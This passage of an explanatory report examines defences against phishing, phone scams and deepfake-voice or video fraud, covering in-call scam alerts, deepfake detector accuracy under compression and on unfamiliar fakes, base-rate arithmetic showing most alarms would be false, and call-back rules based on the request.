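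This is good evidence for a reporting button, but it doesn't show that training made people use it. Employees who received positive feedback on a report were more likely to report again, but they may have been keener to report already, because only people who had correctly reported a bad email got the feedback.

Nobody seems to have measured reporting of phone attacks in the same way. If one target in six reported a suspicious call, roughly the rate for Walmart's simulated emails, a gang that phoned five employees would be reported at least once about 60% of the time. The company would then have to act on the report before the next call, although a prompt warning to staff did not protect Odido.

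### Warnings during the call

People don't have to remember a warning that appears while they are deciding what to do. In the 15-month trial, employees who saw a short warning above suspicious emails took 998 dangerous actions, compared with 2,994 in the group without warnings. Employees who saw a more detailed warning that gave reasons took 893, which was not significantly better than the short warning.

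In a similar study, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026, *SCRIPTMIND*) tested alerts during a simulated phone scam. Ninety South Korean adults, in three groups of 30, listened to a caller who claimed to be a prosecutor's investigator and said that criminals had used bank accounts in the listener's name. One group got no alerts. Another got a single alert when the caller asked for bank details. The third got warnings throughout the call, with a prediction of what the scammer would say next, the national police logo and an alarm tone.

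After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 (certainly an investigator) to 7 (certainly a scammer). The table gives the average ratings.

| Stage of the call | No alerts | One alert, at stage 4 | Alerts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Caller describes an invented case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. Caller links the listener to it | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. Caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
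| 4. Caller asks for bank details | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The three groups differed significantly only at stages 4 and 5. The data suggest that a single alert helps once it appears, although Kim and colleagues conclude that only continuous alerts work. They compared the single alert with no alert over the whole call, including the three stages before it appeared. The single alert produced about three-quarters of the gain from continuous alerts at stage 4 and about nine-tenths at stage 5. With groups of 30, the remaining difference between the two kinds of alert could easily be due to chance.

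The experiment measured suspicion, not compliance. Participants knew in advance that the call might be a scam and had no money at stake. They saw only predictions that had turned out to be accurate, so a live system would do worse. Because everyone heard a scam, the experiment can't show how often a false alert would make someone hang up on a real investigator.

The software behind the alerts classifies calls by their words, not by the voice. The best version, trained on transcripts of 571 real scam cases, classified 98% of test conversations correctly. Half of those conversations were scams, and the harmless ones all involved police officers issuing a genuine summons, so its accuracy on everyday calls might be higher or lower.

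The alert system in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) recognised scam conversations well with several language models, but the paper also didn't test the effect on users, leaving that for a later study. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) lists weaknesses that earlier research found in these models, including biased training data and a tendency to miss real scams.

Phone makers have already built the idea into their products. Google's Scam Detection, released for Pixel phones in the US in 2025, analyses calls on the phone itself and sounds an alert if the conversation resembles a scam. There appears to be no published measurement of how many users hang up or keep their money as a result. At launch, Scam Detection did not run on calls from the user's contacts. This protects privacy, but a criminal could avoid the alert by faking a relative's number, and a cloned voice should be most persuasive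 in such a call.

### What detectors look for

Deepfake detectors look for traces of the software that made the voice or picture, and don't assess the attacker's story. Some audio detectors measure features chosen by people, such as pitch or the resonances of the throat and mouth. Most leading ones now start with a large model trained on ordinary speech, which is then trained on many labelled examples to tell synthetic recordings from real ones.

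Video detectors take two main approaches. Some look for errors in the pixels, such as those at the edge of a swapped face. Others check whether the body behaves naturally, for example whether the skin changes colour as blood flows through it or whether both eyes move together.

*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* describes a detector that tracks where the person on screen is looking. People usually watch the other person's face more closely while listening than while speaking, and a face swap may distort that pattern. The researchers recorded 47 volunteers in conversations of about 11 minutes and made two fake versions of each recording, one with the single-photo tool FaceShifter and one with DeepFaceLive.

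The detector was right 82% of the time. It scored 99% when trained and tested on FaceShifter alone, but only 73% on DeepFaceLive, the tool a well-prepared criminal would choose. Two-thirds of the recordings were fake, so always answering "fake" would have scored 67% if the combined test kept that proportion.

The detector also needs about a minute of video from a one-to-one call, so it would not have suited Arup's group meeting. Glare on glasses makes its estimates badly wrong, and the researchers warn that it could misjudge people with a squint or with social differences that affect eye contact.

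### Phone lines and unfamiliar fakes

Researchers usually measure audio detectors by equal error rate (EER). A detector gives each recording a score and flags it as fake if the score passes a chosen threshold. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags, and random guessing has an EER of 50%.

A phone call compresses the voice, which removes some of the traces detectors rely on. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained a simple detector on clean recordings using 36 features of speech. Its equal error rate (EER) rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when they tested it on recordings that had passed through telephone-style compression. The EER of a version with only four features rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but that version was about as inaccurate on compressed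 recordings.

Newer compression may be a bigger problem for detectors. Some systems use a neural network to compress speech into very little data and rebuild it at the other end, so even a genuine voice arrives partly synthesised. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that ordinary compression such as MP3 weakens detectors moderately, while neural compression weakens them severely.

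Detectors also perform poorly on fakes unlike those they were trained on. *Speech DF Arena* (2025) introduced a public ranking of detectors, all tested on the same 14 collections of recordings. The table shows some of the results from *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), including those for the paper's own detector. "All 14 sets" is the EER when a detector uses the same alarm setting for every collection.

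| Detector | 2019 laboratory set | Recordings from the real world, 2022 | All 14 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (open) | 0.8% | 43.0% | 32.8% |
| XLSR+SLS (open) | 0.2% | 7.5% | 16.1% |
| DF Arena 1B (open) | 1.1% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Hiya (commercial) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Teffic-Audio | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

The detector AASIST was nearly perfect on the laboratory set but little better than chance on real-world recordings. The best detectors have closed much of that gap. Lin and colleagues credit their training method, which included damaging the recordings with background noise, telephone compression and lost data packets. Adding this varied damage cut the overall error rate from 5.4% to 1.5%.

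A detector trained this way may work well over a phone line, but the ranking is weaker evidence of how well it detects the newest clones. All 14 test sets date from 2024 or earlier, and some share sources with the training data. Even Teffic-Audio had an error rate of 7% on its hardest set.

Detectors did worse on fakes that people had circulated. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected video, audio and images from social media and from users of a detection service. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the area under the curve fell by 50% for open video detectors and 48% for open audio detectors, a drop that would leave a nearly perfect detector doing no better than chance. Commercial detectors did better than open ones but were less accurate than forensic analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

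### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector gives poor warnings if fakes are rare. Let *p* be the share of calls that are fake, *h* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine calls that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are right = *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose one call in 10,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. Per 10,000 calls, it will catch 0.95 fakes on average and flag about 100 genuine calls, so about one alarm in 106 will be correct. A detector with Teffic-Audio's error rate of about 1.5% in both directions would do slightly worse, with one correct alarm in 149, because false alarms affect this ratio more than missed fakes do.

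The same detector is far more useful when something else has already narrowed the field. The shares of fakes in this table are invented.

| Calls the detector screens | Fakes per 10,000 | Fakes caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Calls from unknown numbers | 20 | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Calls asking for a change of bank details | 500 | 475 | 95 | 83% |

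A company might therefore run a detector only on risky requests. The danger is that staff will treat a call as genuine because the detector did not flag it. If the detector catches 95% of fakes, about one in 380 unflagged calls in the bottom row is fake. If an unfamiliar clone or a poor line cuts the detection rate to 60%, that rises to one in 48. Clerks who skip the call-back on unflagged calls would then let through 200 frauds for every 10,000 risky calls.

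### Judging the voice or the request

A voice detector can catch only attacks that use a synthetic voice. It would not have flagged the Odido caller or the actors who deceived Tecnimont. It would also flag a bank's own AI customer service and perhaps a person who uses a synthetic voice because of illness.

Suppose complaints understate AI use tenfold, so that 55 of every 1,000 business email compromise frauds involve a fake voice or video. A detector that caught 95% of those fakes would stop at most 52 frauds. A rule that stopped half of all fraudulent requests, whether or not they involved a fake, would stop 500. The detector would stop more frauds than the rule only if fakes appeared in more than half of all frauds and it ran on every one of those calls.

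Judging a request by instinct isn't reliable either, because a persuasive caller can make an odd request seem reasonable. Software that analyzes the conversation also raises false alarms. A company can avoid both problems by basing checks on what the caller wants done. If every change of bank details requires a call-back, nobody has to decide whether the caller seems suspicious.

Detectors are better suited to jobs where the task is to decide whether a recording is genuine. Investigators of a suspected fraud have one recording that is quite likely to be fake and time to examine it, rather than 10,000 innocent calls to screen. An identity-check company that opens accounts from a selfie can't verify the person by calling back, so it needs some other way to reject a substituted face. In both jobs, a false alarm leads to a closer look, and nobody has to decide while a caller is pressing for an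 answer.
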